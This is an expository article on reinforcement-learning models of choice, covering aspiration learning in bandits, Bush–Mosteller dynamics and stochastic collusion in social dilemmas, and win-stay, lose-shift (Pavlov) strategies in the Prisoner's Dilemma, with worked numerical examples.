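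Adaptation can also be harmful. In the table, a learner with an aspiration fixed at 0.3 plays the better arm 84% of the time, compared with 69% if its aspiration adapts. A lower aspiration makes the zeros less discouraging and the payoffs of 1 more encouraging. With a low aspiration, Gilboa and Schmeidler's learner may be satisfied too early, but this one still moves away from an arm after each zero and does not become trapped.

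### Probability matching

Börgers and Sarin attribute the failure to settle to probability matching. Rivas (2011, later published as *Probability matching and reinforcement learning*) defines probability matching as choosing an action with a frequency equal to the probability that it is the best choice. Psychologists and experimental economists have often observed it in people.

For example, suppose one of two lights comes on in each round, the left one 70% of the time, and a player earns 1 for guessing correctly. A player who matches probabilities guesses left 70% of the time and right 30%, and is correct in 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of rounds. A player who always guesses left would be correct in 70% of rounds.

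The learner in the simple version of Börgers and Sarin's model behaves almost like this player. With a fixed aspiration of 0.5, it would match exactly, guessing left 70% of the time. With an adaptive aspiration, H settles at about 0.57 and the learner guesses left about 68% of the time. As in the running bandit, this happens because a learner that usually guesses left also gets most of its disappointments from guessing left. Each disappointment makes it a little more likely to guess right next time, since it does not compare these failures with the many successes of the same guess.

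Rivas shows that reinforcement learning can produce this pattern. When the learner moves in small enough steps, its choice probabilities match too, not only its long-run frequencies. In the running bandit, smaller steps likewise only keep the learner with an adaptive aspiration closer to 69%, which does not help it.

### Does memory make the difference?

Gilboa and Schmeidler's learner remembers averages, which may partly explain the contrast between the two models. Luck affects an average less as the number of pulls grows, whereas Börgers and Sarin's learner reacts to the thousandth zero as strongly as to the first. This can't be the whole explanation if a learner that keeps only probabilities can approach the best arm.

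If H is fixed at 0 in the update rule, payoffs of 0 have no effect and payoffs of 1 make the learner more likely to repeat its choice. The average change in p is then 0.4 × p(1 − p), which is positive whenever p is between 0 and 1. With very small steps, the learner's share on the 0.8 arm approaches 100%. This learner doesn't need averages, but it needs to know the lowest possible payoff. It is also hardly a satisficer, since it never treats a payoff as a failure.

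Börgers, Morales and Sarin (2004), in *Expedient and Monotone Learning Rules*, study which rules lead to this kind of steady improvement when the decision maker starts with little knowledge and gets little feedback. A rule is absolutely expedient if it raises the learner's expected payoff from each round to the next in every environment, and monotone if it raises the probability of choosing the best action. Many rules have these properties, and Börgers and colleagues show that all of them are related to the replicator dynamics of evolutionary game theory, in which a strategy spreads in proportion to the amount by which its payoff exceeds the population's average. The rule with H = 0 is an example. The 0.8 arm's expected payoff exceeds the learner's average payoff by 0.4 × (1 − p), and multiplying this by p gives the average change above. They also find that when there are only two actions,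 one absolutely expedient rule dominates all the others.

The learner with the adaptive aspiration has neither property. When p is 0.8 and the aspiration equals the average payoff of 0.72, its next choice will on average be slightly worse than its last. The problem is therefore partly how it responds to failure, and better memory is not the only remedy.

Steady improvement on average is a weaker guarantee than Gilboa and Schmeidler's. With H = 0 and steps of noticeable size, a few early successes can make the learner so likely to play the 0.4 arm that it never returns to the other. If it starts with equal probabilities and θ = 0.5, this happens about one time in five. With θ = 0.1, the probability is well below 1%, but not zero. Small steps reduce this risk but slow learning. They also work somewhat like a long memory, since the current probability then depends on many past payoffs.

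Fading memory of past rewards need not be harmful either. In *Reinforcement with Fading Memories*, the agent chooses each action with a probability roughly proportional to the rewards from it that she still remembers. Suppose she makes many choices before a typical reward fades, and has recently used both arms of the running bandit equally often. She remembers twice as much reward from the 0.8 arm, so she will choose it about twice as often. After she has done so for a while, she remembers about four times as much reward from it, and its share of her choices continues to grow. This happens because she responds to the total reward she remembers from each arm instead of the average, and the total also depends on how often she has used the arm. As with H = 0, failures do not drive her away from an arm.

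Rivas's final result supports the memory explanation. He considers environments where the learner also observes the payoffs it would have received from the actions it did not choose. None of the reinforcement rules he calls quasi-linear leads to optimal behavior in all of these environments. A learner that kept a running average for each arm would find this problem easy, because it could update every average each round, and the best arm's average would eventually be the highest. More information per round is therefore not enough for a rule that cannot store it in a suitable form. The result covers only quasi-linear rules.

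Averages are reliable only if they cover more and more rounds. In *Limited Memory, Learning, and Stochastic Choice*, Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2026) study agents who recall only a random subset of their past experiences. If the frequencies of an agent's actions converge, the limit is called a stochastic memory equilibrium, in which the agent can keep choosing different actions because different experiences come to mind. For example, suppose a learner recalls five random payoffs from each arm of the running bandit, plays the arm with the higher recalled average and tosses a coin if they are equal. It plays the 0.4 arm about 9% of the time, however many rounds it has played. If it recalled only one payoff from each arm, it would play the 0.4 arm 30% of the time, almost the same as Börgers and Sarin's learner. Fudenberg and colleagues use limited memory to explain, among other things, why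 people react too little to large samples.

In more skewed problems, a limited memory can lead a decision maker to choose the worse option more often than the better one. Erin Giffin and Erik Lillethun show this in *Long-Run Choice Anomalies in Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Memory* (2025) for a decision maker with unbiased learning and a long but finite memory. They find such reversals for almost all preferences, particularly when payoff differences are heavily skewed. Colgate University's *New Research on Choice Anomalies, Cyberwars, and Information Design* mentions an application to insurance, where people may prefer the small, frequent gain from not paying a premium despite a rare large loss.

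A simplified version shows how this can happen. Suppose that in 99 rounds out of 100 going uninsured gains 1, and in the other it loses 200, an average loss of about 1 per round, while being insured yields 0. A learner remembers the last 50 rounds, chooses the option with the better remembered average and retries any option it has forgotten. It goes uninsured for about 100 rounds until it suffers a loss, then buys insurance for the 50 rounds it remembers that loss, so it is uninsured about two thirds of the time. If it remembered 200 rounds, this would fall to one third. But if the loss were ten times as large and ten times as rare, even the learner with the longer memory would be uninsured in about 83% of rounds. Giffin and Lillethun likewise find that a longer memory makes reversals less severe but does not rule them out.

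The running bandit is less vulnerable to this, because neither arm has rare extreme payoffs. A learner that remembered the last 50 payoffs from each arm would almost always see that the 0.8 arm has the higher average.

When rewards can change over time, choosing by averages over a recent window can fail even if the learner sees the reward of every option in every round. In *Online Learning with Bounded Recall*, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2022) study learners whose choice depends only on the last M rewards. They prove that any learner that runs a standard algorithm favoring options with high past averages on those M rounds alone can have constant regret per round, so its total regret grows in proportion to T. They then construct a different algorithm for the same limited recall, which suggests that regret depends on how a learner uses the rewards it remembers as well as on how many it remembers.

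## Bush–Mosteller learning with fixed aspirations in social dilemmas

Börgers and Sarin's learner stores only choice probabilities, and with a fixed aspiration between 0 and 1 it never settles on the 0.8 arm, because that arm sometimes pays 0. Two such learners can settle if they play the running Prisoner's Dilemma example with each other. Mutual cooperation pays each learner 3 every time, so the payoff never falls short if both aspirations are 3 or lower. However, they must first reach mutual cooperation, and neither learner's rule represents the other player.

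### The rule

The psychologist Robert Bush and the statistician Frederick Mosteller published the learning rule in 1955. It formalizes Thorndike's "law of effect", which was drawn from late 19th-century animal experiments. Under this law, responses followed by satisfaction become more likely and those followed by discomfort become less likely. The sociologists Michael Macy and Andreas Flache adapted the rule to two-player games in 2002. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts (2008) replicated their model and worked out much of its long-run behavior in *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas*.

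After each round, a player does two things:

1. Calculate the stimulus, which is (payoff − aspiration) divided by the largest gap between the aspiration and any payoff in the game. The result always lies between −1 and 1.
2. Change the probability q of the action just taken. If the stimulus is positive, q rises by rate × stimulus × (1 − q). If it is negative, q falls by rate × |stimulus| × q.

The learning rate is between 0 and 1. This rule is the simple version of Börgers and Sarin's rule with the aspiration held fixed, except that it expresses the step size differently.

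In the running Prisoner's Dilemma with an aspiration of 2, the largest gap is also 2, since payoffs go from 0 to 4. With a learning rate of 0.5 and both players starting at a 50% probability of cooperation, one round has these effects:

| Own action, other's action | Payoff | Stimulus | New probability of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0 | −1 | 0.25 |
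| Defect, cooperate | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Defect, defect | 1 | −0.5 | 0.625 |

Mutual defection makes both players more likely to cooperate, because the payoff of 1 is below their aspiration and each becomes less likely to repeat its action. When only one player defects, the cooperator becomes less likely to cooperate and the defector more likely to defect, by the same amount at this aspiration level. Players who start with equal probabilities of cooperating therefore keep them equal. All four outcomes are equally likely in the first round, so the average new probability of cooperating is about 0.44, slightly below the initial 0.5.

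### The rest point and the way out of it

Let p be each player's probability of cooperation. The players choose the same action with probability p² + (1 − p)², which raises p by ½(1 − p) times the learning rate. They choose different actions with probability 2p(1 − p), which lowers p by p times the learning rate. Leaving out the learning rate, the expected change is

½(1 − p) × [p² + (1 − p)²] − 2p²(1 − p) = ½(1 − p) × [(1 − p)² − 3p²].

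This expected change in p is zero at p = 1 and where (1 − p)² = 3p², which gives p = 0.37. The probability of cooperation rises on average when it is below 0.37 and falls when it is above. Macy and Flache called such a point a self-correcting equilibrium. At this point, both players cooperate in 13% of rounds, both defect in 40%, and they choose different actions in the rest. Each player earns 1.73 per round on average, below its aspiration and well below the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation.

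On average, p moves toward 0.37 from every value except p = 1, yet the players do not stay at 0.37 forever. Suppose both have reached p = 0.9 by chance, with a learning rate of 0.5. There is an 81% chance that both cooperate in the next round, which would raise p to 0.925. A one-sided defection has an 18% chance, but it would halve p to 0.45. The expected change in p is −0.06, although p is most likely to rise. Each further round of mutual cooperation also makes the next one more likely. From 0.9, according to Izquierdo and colleagues, there is a 44% chance that neither player ever defects again.

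To leave the rest point, the players need a run of rounds in which their actions match. Four in a row raise p from 0.37 to 0.80, whether the players both cooperate or both defect in each one. The probability of such a run is about 9%. From 0.80, the probability that both then cooperate forever is about 18%. Most attempts fail, but the players can keep trying until one succeeds.

Flache and Macy (2002) use the term "stochastic collusion" for a random walk into a cooperative equilibrium that then reinforces itself. They found that both the Bush–Mosteller model and Roth and Erev's payoff-matching model predict it, and they combined the two in a more general model. The players collude only in that they end up cooperating. They make no agreement or threat, and neither expects the other to return a favor.

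Players in this model approach lock-in but never reach it. A probability of cooperating that starts between 0 and 1 never becomes exactly 1 in a finite number of rounds, so a defection is always possible. Izquierdo and colleagues began their work because this seemed to contradict Macy and Flache's simulations, in which the proportion of runs that locked into mutual cooperation reached 100% in some experiments. They explain that the probability of defection can shrink fast enough for an endless run of cooperation to have a positive probability. A simulated run that shows a probability of exactly 1 has departed from the model, perhaps through rounding errors.

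### Higher and lower aspirations

In the running Prisoner's Dilemma example, mutual cooperation can lock in when aspirations are below 3, and mutual defection can lock in when they are below 1. Outcomes where one player cooperates and the other defects can lock in only when aspirations are below 0, where every payoff is satisfactory.

For an aspiration A between 1 and 3, the same derivation as before gives a rest point where

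(A − 1) × (1 − p)² = (A + 1) × p².

This table gives the results for five aspirations:

| Aspiration of both players | Outcomes that satisfy both | Cooperation at the rest point | Eventual outcome without trembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | mutual cooperation, mutual defection | no rest point between 0 and 1 | lock-in on one of the two |
| 1.5 | mutual cooperation | 31% | mutual cooperation |
| 2 | mutual cooperation | 37% | mutual cooperation |
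| 2.5 | mutual cooperation | 40% | mutual cooperation |
| 3.5 | none | 43% | never settles |

In a 2007 paper, Izquierdo and colleagues proved the results used in the last column. If at least one outcome satisfies both players, most systems of this kind, including all those with fixed aspirations that Macy and Flache studied, converge to such an outcome. If several outcomes satisfy both players, and both start with probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, the system has a positive chance of converging to each of them. If no outcome satisfies both players, their probabilities keep moving, and the long-run distribution of these probabilities does not depend on the starting point.

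An aspiration of 3.5 prevents the players from settling for mutual cooperation, even though no other outcome gives both of them more. With small learning steps, they cooperate about 43% of the time and earn about 1.86 each. An aspiration of 0.5 makes mutual defection acceptable, and the probability of cooperation is then expected to fall from any value between 0 and 1. Players can still reach mutual cooperation if they start out likely to cooperate. In 10,000 simulated runs with a learning rate of 0.5 and a starting cooperation probability of 0.9, Izquierdo and colleagues found that about 70% led to mutual cooperation and about 30% to mutual defection.

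The best fixed aspirations are therefore those between the payoffs from mutual defection and mutual cooperation. Similarly, in the bandit problem, a threshold between the best and second-best arms leads a satisficer to the best arm. In the social dilemma, however, two learners with an aspiration of 2 end up at the outcome with the largest total payoff, although each would earn more by defecting while the other cooperates.

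### Three social dilemmas

Macy and Flache also studied Chicken and Stag Hunt. In Chicken, mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players, so a player who expects the other to defect does better by cooperating. In Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation is the best outcome for both, and the only reason to defect is fear that the other player will. The Prisoner's Dilemma combines this fear with the temptation, also present in Chicken, to defect against a cooperator.

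Rearranging the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0 produces all three games. With an aspiration of 2 and a learning rate of 0.5, the rule gives these figures:

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual cooperation | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Defecting on a cooperator | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Cooperating with a defector | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mutual defection | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cooperation at the rest point | 37% | 50% | 50% |
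| Chance, from p = 0.5, that both cooperate in every round from now on | 0.8% | 0.8% | 8.3% |

In all three games, an aspiration of 2 is above the payoff a player can guarantee itself and below the payoff from mutual cooperation, so by Izquierdo and colleagues' theorem the players converge to mutual cooperation with probability 1. The last row shows why they should get there sooner in Stag Hunt. Mutual cooperation yields 4 there, which makes its stimulus twice as large as in the other two games. Each round of mutual cooperation therefore halves a player's probability of defecting, compared with a reduction of a quarter in the other games.

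When aspirations are below 1, players in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt can lock into mutual defection. In Chicken, mutual defection gives each player 0, so players with aspirations between 0 and 1 can't lock into it, but they can lock into an unfair outcome in which one player gets 4 and the other gets 1.

Stag Hunt also led Izquierdo and colleagues to revise the definition of a self-correcting equilibrium. Macy and Flache required only that the expected change be zero and that both success and failure remain possible. With an aspiration of 0.5, the point where both Stag Hunt players cooperate half the time meets this definition, but a small deviation can lead them toward one of the two lock-ins. The revised definition also requires that players return to the equilibrium after a small deviation, as they do at 0.37 in the running Prisoner's Dilemma example.

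### Fast and slow learners

The theorem does not establish how long convergence takes. Izquierdo and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of the running Prisoner's Dilemma for each of two learning rates, with both players starting at a cooperation probability of 0.5 and an aspiration of 2. At a rate of 0.5, both players were almost certain to cooperate after 512 rounds in nearly all runs. At a rate of 1/16, the cooperation probabilities were still clustered around 0.37 after 2,097,152 rounds.

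Slow learning makes escape from the rest point much harder because each round changes so little. At the faster rate, four matching rounds in a row take the players from 0.37 to 0.80. At a rate of 1/16, they need about 36 in a row, which has roughly a one in a billion chance of happening. This understates the chance of escape, since an escape can include a few mismatched rounds, but it helps explain why two million rounds were not enough.

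Izquierdo and colleagues divide the slow learners' play into periods, with terms they take from Binmore and Samuelson:

- The short run is the starting point, here p = 0.5.
- In the medium run, luck evens out and p follows its expected path. At a rate of 1/16 it covers most of the distance from 0.5 to 0.37 in about 30 rounds.
- In the long run, p stays near 0.37. A single round moves it by only about 0.02, and it rarely strays more than about 0.1 from the rest point.
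- In the ultralong run, a sufficiently lucky sequence finally occurs and the players lock into mutual cooperation.

Fast learners go through these stages so quickly that the stages are almost indistinguishable. For slow learners, the ultralong run may begin too late to matter in practice. An observer who watched two slow learners for a million rounds would reasonably conclude that they never settle, even though they eventually would.

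In a bandit problem, small learning steps protect the learner from a run of bad luck. In the social dilemma, the players need a run of luck to escape a poor average outcome, and small steps prevent this escape. Learners that take large steps are easily misled by chance in both problems, but in the social dilemma cooperation starts when both players are misled at the same time.

### Lock-ins and trembles

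Izquierdo and colleagues then let the players make mistakes. Each player chooses an action as before, but carries out the other one with a small probability ε. Mutual cooperation can no longer last forever, and the long-run distribution of the players' probabilities of cooperating no longer depends on their initial values.

In the running Prisoner's Dilemma example with an aspiration of 2 and a learning rate of 0.5, one mistaken defection returns two fully cooperative players to p = 0.5, the starting point of the simulations. With ε = 0.001, this happens about once in 500 rounds of cooperation. The players then return to mutual cooperation fairly quickly and stay there until the next mistake. With a learning rate of 0.25, they usually need many more rounds to return, so the same mistakes reduce cooperation more. More frequent mistakes also reduce the time players spend near mutual cooperation.

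Mistakes can also determine which of two lock-ins players reach. With an aspiration of 0.5 and a start at 0.9, play without mistakes usually leads to mutual cooperation, but simulations with rare mistakes moved toward mutual defection in the long run.

The reason is that a single error affects the two lock-ins differently. Near mutual cooperation, a player who defects by mistake gets 4 and becomes more likely to defect again, while the other gets 0 and becomes less likely to cooperate. Near mutual defection, a player who cooperates by mistake gets 0 and becomes less likely to cooperate, while the other gets 4 for defecting. Only two simultaneous mistakes would lead the players away from mutual defection. This conclusion rests on simulations and a plausible argument, and Izquierdo and colleagues left a general account of which lock-ins survive rare mistakes to future work.

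An aspiration between 1 and 3 is thus more valuable with trembles than without them. Mistakes can still interrupt cooperation, but the aspiration prevents mutual defection from replacing it permanently.

### Moody cooperation in people

People in repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas often learn to cooperate, but most of the reinforcement models fitted to laboratory data had failed to predict this. Erev and Roth (2001), cited by Izquierdo and colleagues, argue that the models failed because they let players learn only single actions. If players can also learn strategies such as tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last action, reinforcement can account for the cooperation.

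When people play with several neighbors at once, those who have just cooperated are more likely to cooperate again if many of their neighbors cooperated too. Those who have just defected pay little attention to what their neighbors did. Researchers call this pattern moody conditional cooperation, and several experiments on networks have found it.

Ezaki, Horita and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin*, showed that Bush–Mosteller learners can produce this pattern without observing their neighbors. They placed 100 simulated players on a 10 × 10 grid whose opposite edges were joined. Each player chose one action per round and used it against all four neighbors. The payoffs were those of the running example, except that defecting against a cooperator earned 5. The game lasted 25 rounds, as is typical of such experiments, and each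 player carried out the action it had not chosen 20% of the time. The stimulus was tanh[β × (average payoff − aspiration)], an S-shaped function between −1 and 1 whose steepness depends on the sensitivity β.

Suppose the aspiration is 0.5 and β is 0.4. A player who cooperates gets an average of 0 if no neighbor cooperates and 3 if all do, so its payoff indirectly reflects how cooperative the neighbors were. If its intended probability of cooperation was 0.5, it falls to 0.40 after a payoff of 0 and rises to 0.88 after a payoff of 3. A player who defects always gets at least 1, which exceeds the aspiration, so its probability of cooperation falls whatever the neighbors do. It falls further if they cooperated, because exploiting them yields a higher payoff. But players who have just defected tend to have a low probability of cooperation already, so their neighbors' behavior makes less difference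 to it. If the intended probability was 0.1, the actual probability in the next round, including errors, is 0.25 after defecting among defectors and 0.20 after defecting among cooperators.

Average cooperation over 1,000 simulations fell for about the first 20 rounds and then stayed level, much as in the experiments. The moody pattern appeared for aspirations between 0 and 1, provided β was not too small. At an aspiration of 2, it disappeared, and players surrounded by defectors were more likely to cooperate after defecting than after cooperating, the opposite of what people do. At −1, every payoff was satisfactory, so players mostly repeated their actions regardless of what their neighbors did.

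Ezaki and colleagues argue that the aspiration has to be low. After defecting, a moody player behaves the same whether it received 1 or 5, so either both payoffs satisfy it or both disappoint it. If 5 disappointed it, then 3 from mutual cooperation would too, and it would not keep cooperating among cooperators. Both payoffs must therefore be satisfactory, which puts the aspiration below 1.

They compare this account with several others:

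- Cimini and Sánchez (2014) had already derived moody cooperation from Bush–Mosteller learning. Their players observe how many neighbors cooperated and adjust the numbers in a conditional rule. Ezaki and colleagues object that nearly every outcome of that model is moody by construction, the only exception being unconditional defection.
- Win-stay, lose-shift, which corresponds to an aspiration between 1 and 3 and an extremely high sensitivity, produced the moody pattern in Cimini and Sánchez's model. In Ezaki and colleagues' simulations, it did not.
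- A player who cooperates until the first disappointment and then defects for good resembles a very sensitive learner with an aspiration between 0 and 1. This fixed strategy, with errors added, did not produce the pattern either, so gradual learning seems to be necessary.
- Directional learning, in which players keep raising or lowering their contributions for as long as this pays, failed over a wide range of settings.

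The pattern appeared on random networks and in groups of five as well as on the grid, and it persisted when up to half the players always defected. Ezaki and colleagues also simulated a public goods game, in which four players each decide how much of one unit to put into a common pool. The pool grows by 60% and everyone gets an equal share. The learners showed moody cooperation here too, if contributions above a certain level counted as cooperation. Earlier experiments with this game had looked only for ordinary conditional cooperation, so this result is a prediction that new data could refute.

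Ezaki and colleagues compared the general shape of the simulated patterns with published results but did not fit the model to individual players' choices, so the match with people is less close than it may seem. Several mechanisms can produce one upward-sloping line and one flat one. A better test would vary payoffs while keeping the neighbors' behavior constant, because Ezaki and colleagues' learners respond only to payoffs, while Cimini and Sánchez's players also look at what the neighbors did.

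*Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity* applies the same rule to a related laboratory design, with 20 players on a ring. In one treatment players keep the same neighbors throughout, and in the other they change places after every round. The Bush–Mosteller rule doesn't use the identities of a player's neighbors, so the treatments can differ in the model only through the payoffs players receive.

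If people do have aspirations below 1, lasting cooperation is unlikely, because in the running Prisoner's Dilemma mutual defection then satisfies both players and rare mistakes favor it. Ezaki and colleagues suggest that low aspirations may protect people from exploitation by those who never contribute, who make up between 2.5% and 33% of participants in public goods experiments. Against an opponent who always defects, a learner with an aspiration of 2 is never satisfied and, with small learning steps, continues to cooperate in about 41% of rounds. A learner with an aspiration of 0.5 is satisfied with the mutual-defection payoff of 1 and stops cooperating.

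### Groups and the cooperation ceiling

*The Cooperation Ceiling* (Foster, Knight and Krapohl, 2026) compares learners who look at their own payoffs with learners who copy others. In its model, N players repeatedly choose between cooperation and defection, and they may differ in what they contribute and earn. Under an imitation rule, a player is more likely to adopt an action if those who use it earn more. Foster and colleagues prove that under this rule, cooperators make up at most half the population on average in the long run if every defector always earns more than every cooperator and random switches favor neither action.

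The proof compares the population with an imaginary one in which everyone earns the same. Imitation then favors neither action, so each accounts for half of all choices in the long run. In the real population defectors earn more, so every switch to defection is at least as likely as in the imaginary one, and every switch to cooperation is at most as likely. The share of cooperators can therefore only be lower. The theorem also requires that in the equal-pay population a more cooperative state never leads to a less cooperative future. The two standard imitation rules that Foster and colleagues consider meet this condition.

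The ceiling does not apply to aspiration dynamics, in which a randomly chosen player switches actions with probability

1/(1 + exp[β × (payoff − aspiration)]).

This player remembers nothing from earlier rounds. It switches more than half the time if its payoff is below its aspiration and less than half the time if its payoff is above.

Foster and colleagues tested the rules in a public goods game with N players, from two to eight, where the total contribution is multiplied by r and divided equally. None of the 56,000 parameter settings for the two imitation rules exceeded one half. Of the 280,000 settings for aspiration dynamics, 36% did, but all of these had r above N. A player who contributes one unit then gets back more than one unit from its own contribution alone, so cooperating is in its own interest. In a simulation with 100 players and r above N, aspiration dynamics stayed only just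 above one half.

The result therefore shows a weakness of imitation more than a strength of aspirations. Imitators keep defecting even when each of them would gain by cooperating, because defectors always earn more than cooperators in the same group. Aspiration learners can recognize that they earn more by cooperating if their aspiration lies between what they would earn by defecting and what they would earn by cooperating. If it is lower, defectors are satisfied, and if it is higher, everyone is dissatisfied and switches about equally often from both actions.

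The Prisoner's Dilemma used as the running example is, apart from an extra 1 for each player in every round, a two-player public goods game in which each player can contribute 4 and r = 1.5, so it belongs to the class with r below N. At an aspiration of 2, aspiration dynamics without random switches leads to about 40% cooperation for β = 1 and 35% for β = 2, close to the Bush–Mosteller rest point of 37%. But cooperation does not lock in. With β = 1, a player who reconsiders after mutual cooperation switches to defection 27% of the time, no matter how long cooperation has lasted, whereas a Bush–Mosteller player becomes less likely to defect with every round of mutual cooperation.

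Raising β makes satisfied players more likely to repeat their actions, but cooperation falls toward one third. Only one player at a time can switch in this model. After mutual defection, one player tries cooperation alone, gets 0 and switches back, while the other gets 4 and has no reason to switch. In Bush–Mosteller learning, both players respond to the same disappointing round, so they can move toward cooperation together.

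## Win-stay, lose-shift

A win-stay, lose-shift learner remembers only the last round. It repeats its action if the payoff reached its aspiration level and switches otherwise, whereas the Bush–Mosteller rule only lowers the probability of an action that led to a disappointing payoff. Win-stay, lose-shift never settles on one arm in the running bandit example, but it can keep both players cooperating in the running Prisoner's Dilemma example.

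### Three quarters of the rounds on the better arm

Robbins's two-coin learner follows this rule. Let x be the probability that it plays the 0.8 arm of the two-arm running bandit in a given round. It plays that arm in the next round if it was there and succeeded, or if it was on the 0.4 arm and failed, so the new probability is

0.8x + 0.6(1 − x) = 0.6 + 0.2x.

This equals x when

x = 0.6/(0.2 + 0.6) = 75%.

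A learner that picks its first arm at random has a 50% chance of playing the better arm in round 1, then 70%, 74% and 74.8% in the next three rounds.

The learner keeps switching arms even after these probabilities settle. A visit to the 0.8 arm lasts five pulls on average and a visit to the 0.4 arm about 1.7, and every visit ends because each arm sometimes pays 0. If the better arm always paid 1, the learner would stay on it permanently after finding it. If the arms paid 1 with probability 0.2 and 0.1, the learner would play the better one only 53% of the time, since both would pay 0 in most rounds. The largest loss Robbins found occurs when one coin never lands heads and the other lands heads about 59% of the time.

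The learner does better if it judges an arm by several pulls. In *Win Stay—Lose Shift* (1997), Martin Posch lets players average their payoffs over several rounds before they compare the result with the aspiration. Suppose the bandit learner plays in blocks of ten pulls and keeps an arm if the block's average is at least 0.6. It then leaves the 0.8 arm after 3.3% of blocks and the 0.4 arm after 83%, so it plays the better arm 96% of the time but never stops switching.

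### Two players and one mistake

Kraines and Kraines studied the rule in the Prisoner's Dilemma in 1989 and called it Pavlov. *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1993) uses the same name.

With an aspiration between 1 and 3, payoffs of 3 and 4 are successes and payoffs of 0 and 1 are failures. A Pavlov player therefore cooperates if both players did the same thing in the last round, and defects if they did different things. The table shows how two Pavlov players and two tit-for-tat players behave after the first player in each pair defects by mistake in round 2. C stands for cooperation and D for defection.

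| Round | Two Pavlov players | Payoffs | Two tit-for-tat players | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, C | 3, 3 | C, C | 3, 3 |
| 2 | D, C | 4, 0 | D, C | 4, 0 |
| 3 | D, D | 1, 1 | C, D | 0, 4 |
| 4 | C, C | 3, 3 | D, C | 4, 0 |
| 5 | C, C | 3, 3 | C, D | 0, 4 |

In round 3, the Pavlov player who made the mistake defects again because it got 4, and the other switches to defection because it got 0. Both then get 1, which is below their aspiration level, so both switch back to cooperation two rounds after the mistake. The player who made the mistake earns 5 over rounds 2 and 3, instead of the 6 it would have earned by cooperating.

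If one tit-for-tat player defects by mistake against another, the two then take turns defecting, because each copies the other's last action, and they average 2 each. A second mistake can end this, but it is as likely to lead to mutual defection as to mutual cooperation. If mistakes are rare and equally likely for both players, each averages 2 in the long run, the same as if both chose their actions by coin toss. Two Pavlov players who each make a mistake in 1% of rounds cooperate 97% of the time and average 2.94.

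The quick recovery requires both players to move at the same time. Wedekind and Milinski (1996), in *Human Cooperation in the Simultaneous and the Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, note that Pavlov wins computer simulations only under this condition. If players take turns, the winner is generous tit-for-tat, which sometimes cooperates after a defection. Pavlov does worse in this case because, if each player responds to the latest move of each side, one mistaken defection starts the sequence defect, defect, cooperate, which repeats until someone makes another mistake.

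### Players who always defect

A Pavlov player does badly against an opponent who always defects. It cooperates and gets 0, switches to defection and gets 1, and then switches back because 1 is also below its aspiration level. It cooperates every other round and averages 0.5, while the defector alternates between 4 and 1 and averages 2.5. A tit-for-tat player gets 0 from the defector in the first round and 1 in every later round.

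A few defectors in a population of Pavlov players thus average halfway between the temptation payoff, which a player gets for defecting on a cooperator, and the mutual-defection payoff. The Pavlov players mostly meet each other and earn the mutual-cooperation payoff. They stay ahead if

mutual-cooperation payoff > (temptation payoff + mutual-defection payoff)/2.

The running game satisfies this condition, since 3 is greater than 2.5. The political scientist Robert Axelrod used payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 in his computer tournaments, which make the two sides equal at 3, so mistakes determine which strategy earns more. If everyone errs in 1% of rounds, Pavlov players earn 2.951 against each other and a defector earns 2.985 against them, so defection spreads.

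Even in the running game, the condition protects Pavlov players only while defectors are a minority. If half the population always defects, a Pavlov player averages (3 + 0.5)/2 = 1.75 over all its opponents, and a defector averages the same, (2.5 + 1)/2 = 1.75. A small number of Pavlov players therefore cannot spread in a population of defectors if everyone meets everyone else equally often.

One remedy is to resume cooperation more slowly. In *Evolutionary dynamics under coordinated reciprocity* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), each player keeps a count that rises by one when both players choose the same action and falls by one when they choose different actions. The player cooperates only when the count has reached a threshold, and a mismatch at the threshold resets the count to zero. With a threshold of 1, this rule is win-stay, lose-shift.

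They study a game in which cooperation costs a player c and gives the other player b. The running Prisoner's Dilemma is such a game, with b = 3 and c = 1, plus 1 for each player in every round. With a threshold of k, a constant defector collects b once and then has to wait k rounds for the next chance, so it averages b/(k + 1). Players who cooperate with each other get b − c. The defector gains nothing by this if

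k ≥ c/(b − c),

which is also the condition Zhang, Lin and colleagues derive for the rule to be an equilibrium against every other strategy. For k = 1 it becomes b ≥ 2c, the same as the condition above with a tie allowed. If b were only 1.25 times c, the threshold would have to be at least 4. The price is a slower return to cooperation after a mistake, so players with higher thresholds cooperate somewhat less with each other.

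### Why Pavlov succeeded in evolutionary simulations

Nowak and Sigmund tested Pavlov by simulating populations with many strategies, each defined by probabilities of cooperating instead of fixed responses. Strategies with higher payoffs spread, and mutation kept adding new ones. In earlier simulations of this kind, players could react only to the opponent's last move, and generous tit-for-tat did best. Pavlov also depends on the player's own last move, so those simulations could not have produced it.

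Pavlov succeeds, which Nowak and Sigmund had not expected, because it has two advantages over tit-for-tat: its players correct mistakes, and they exploit players who always cooperate. In the running game, a Pavlov player who defects on such an opponent by mistake gets 4 and keeps defecting until one of them makes another mistake. When mistakes are rare, the Pavlov player defects half the time and averages 3.5, while the opponent averages 1.5. Players who always cooperate therefore can't spread among Pavlov players, who average nearly 3 against each other.

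Unconditional cooperators can spread among tit-for-tat players. They end each bout of retaliation after a round or two and earn nearly 3 per round against tit-for-tat players, who earn only 2 against each other. Once unconditional cooperators are common, defectors can easily exploit them. Win-stay, lose-shift keeps them from becoming common by exploiting them itself, though this looks like a flaw in a cooperative rule.

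### Pavlov players in experiments

Wedekind and Milinski also tested the idea on people. About 70% of their subjects played in Pavlov-like ways and the rest resembled tit-for-tat players, according to a summary by the blogger srconstantin (2018). Subjects kept the same style whether or not it suited the version of the game. The Pavlov-like players kept exploiting partners who didn't resist, but they eventually stopped cooperating with constant defectors. A learner that remembers only one round could not do this, so the rule describes only part of their behavior.

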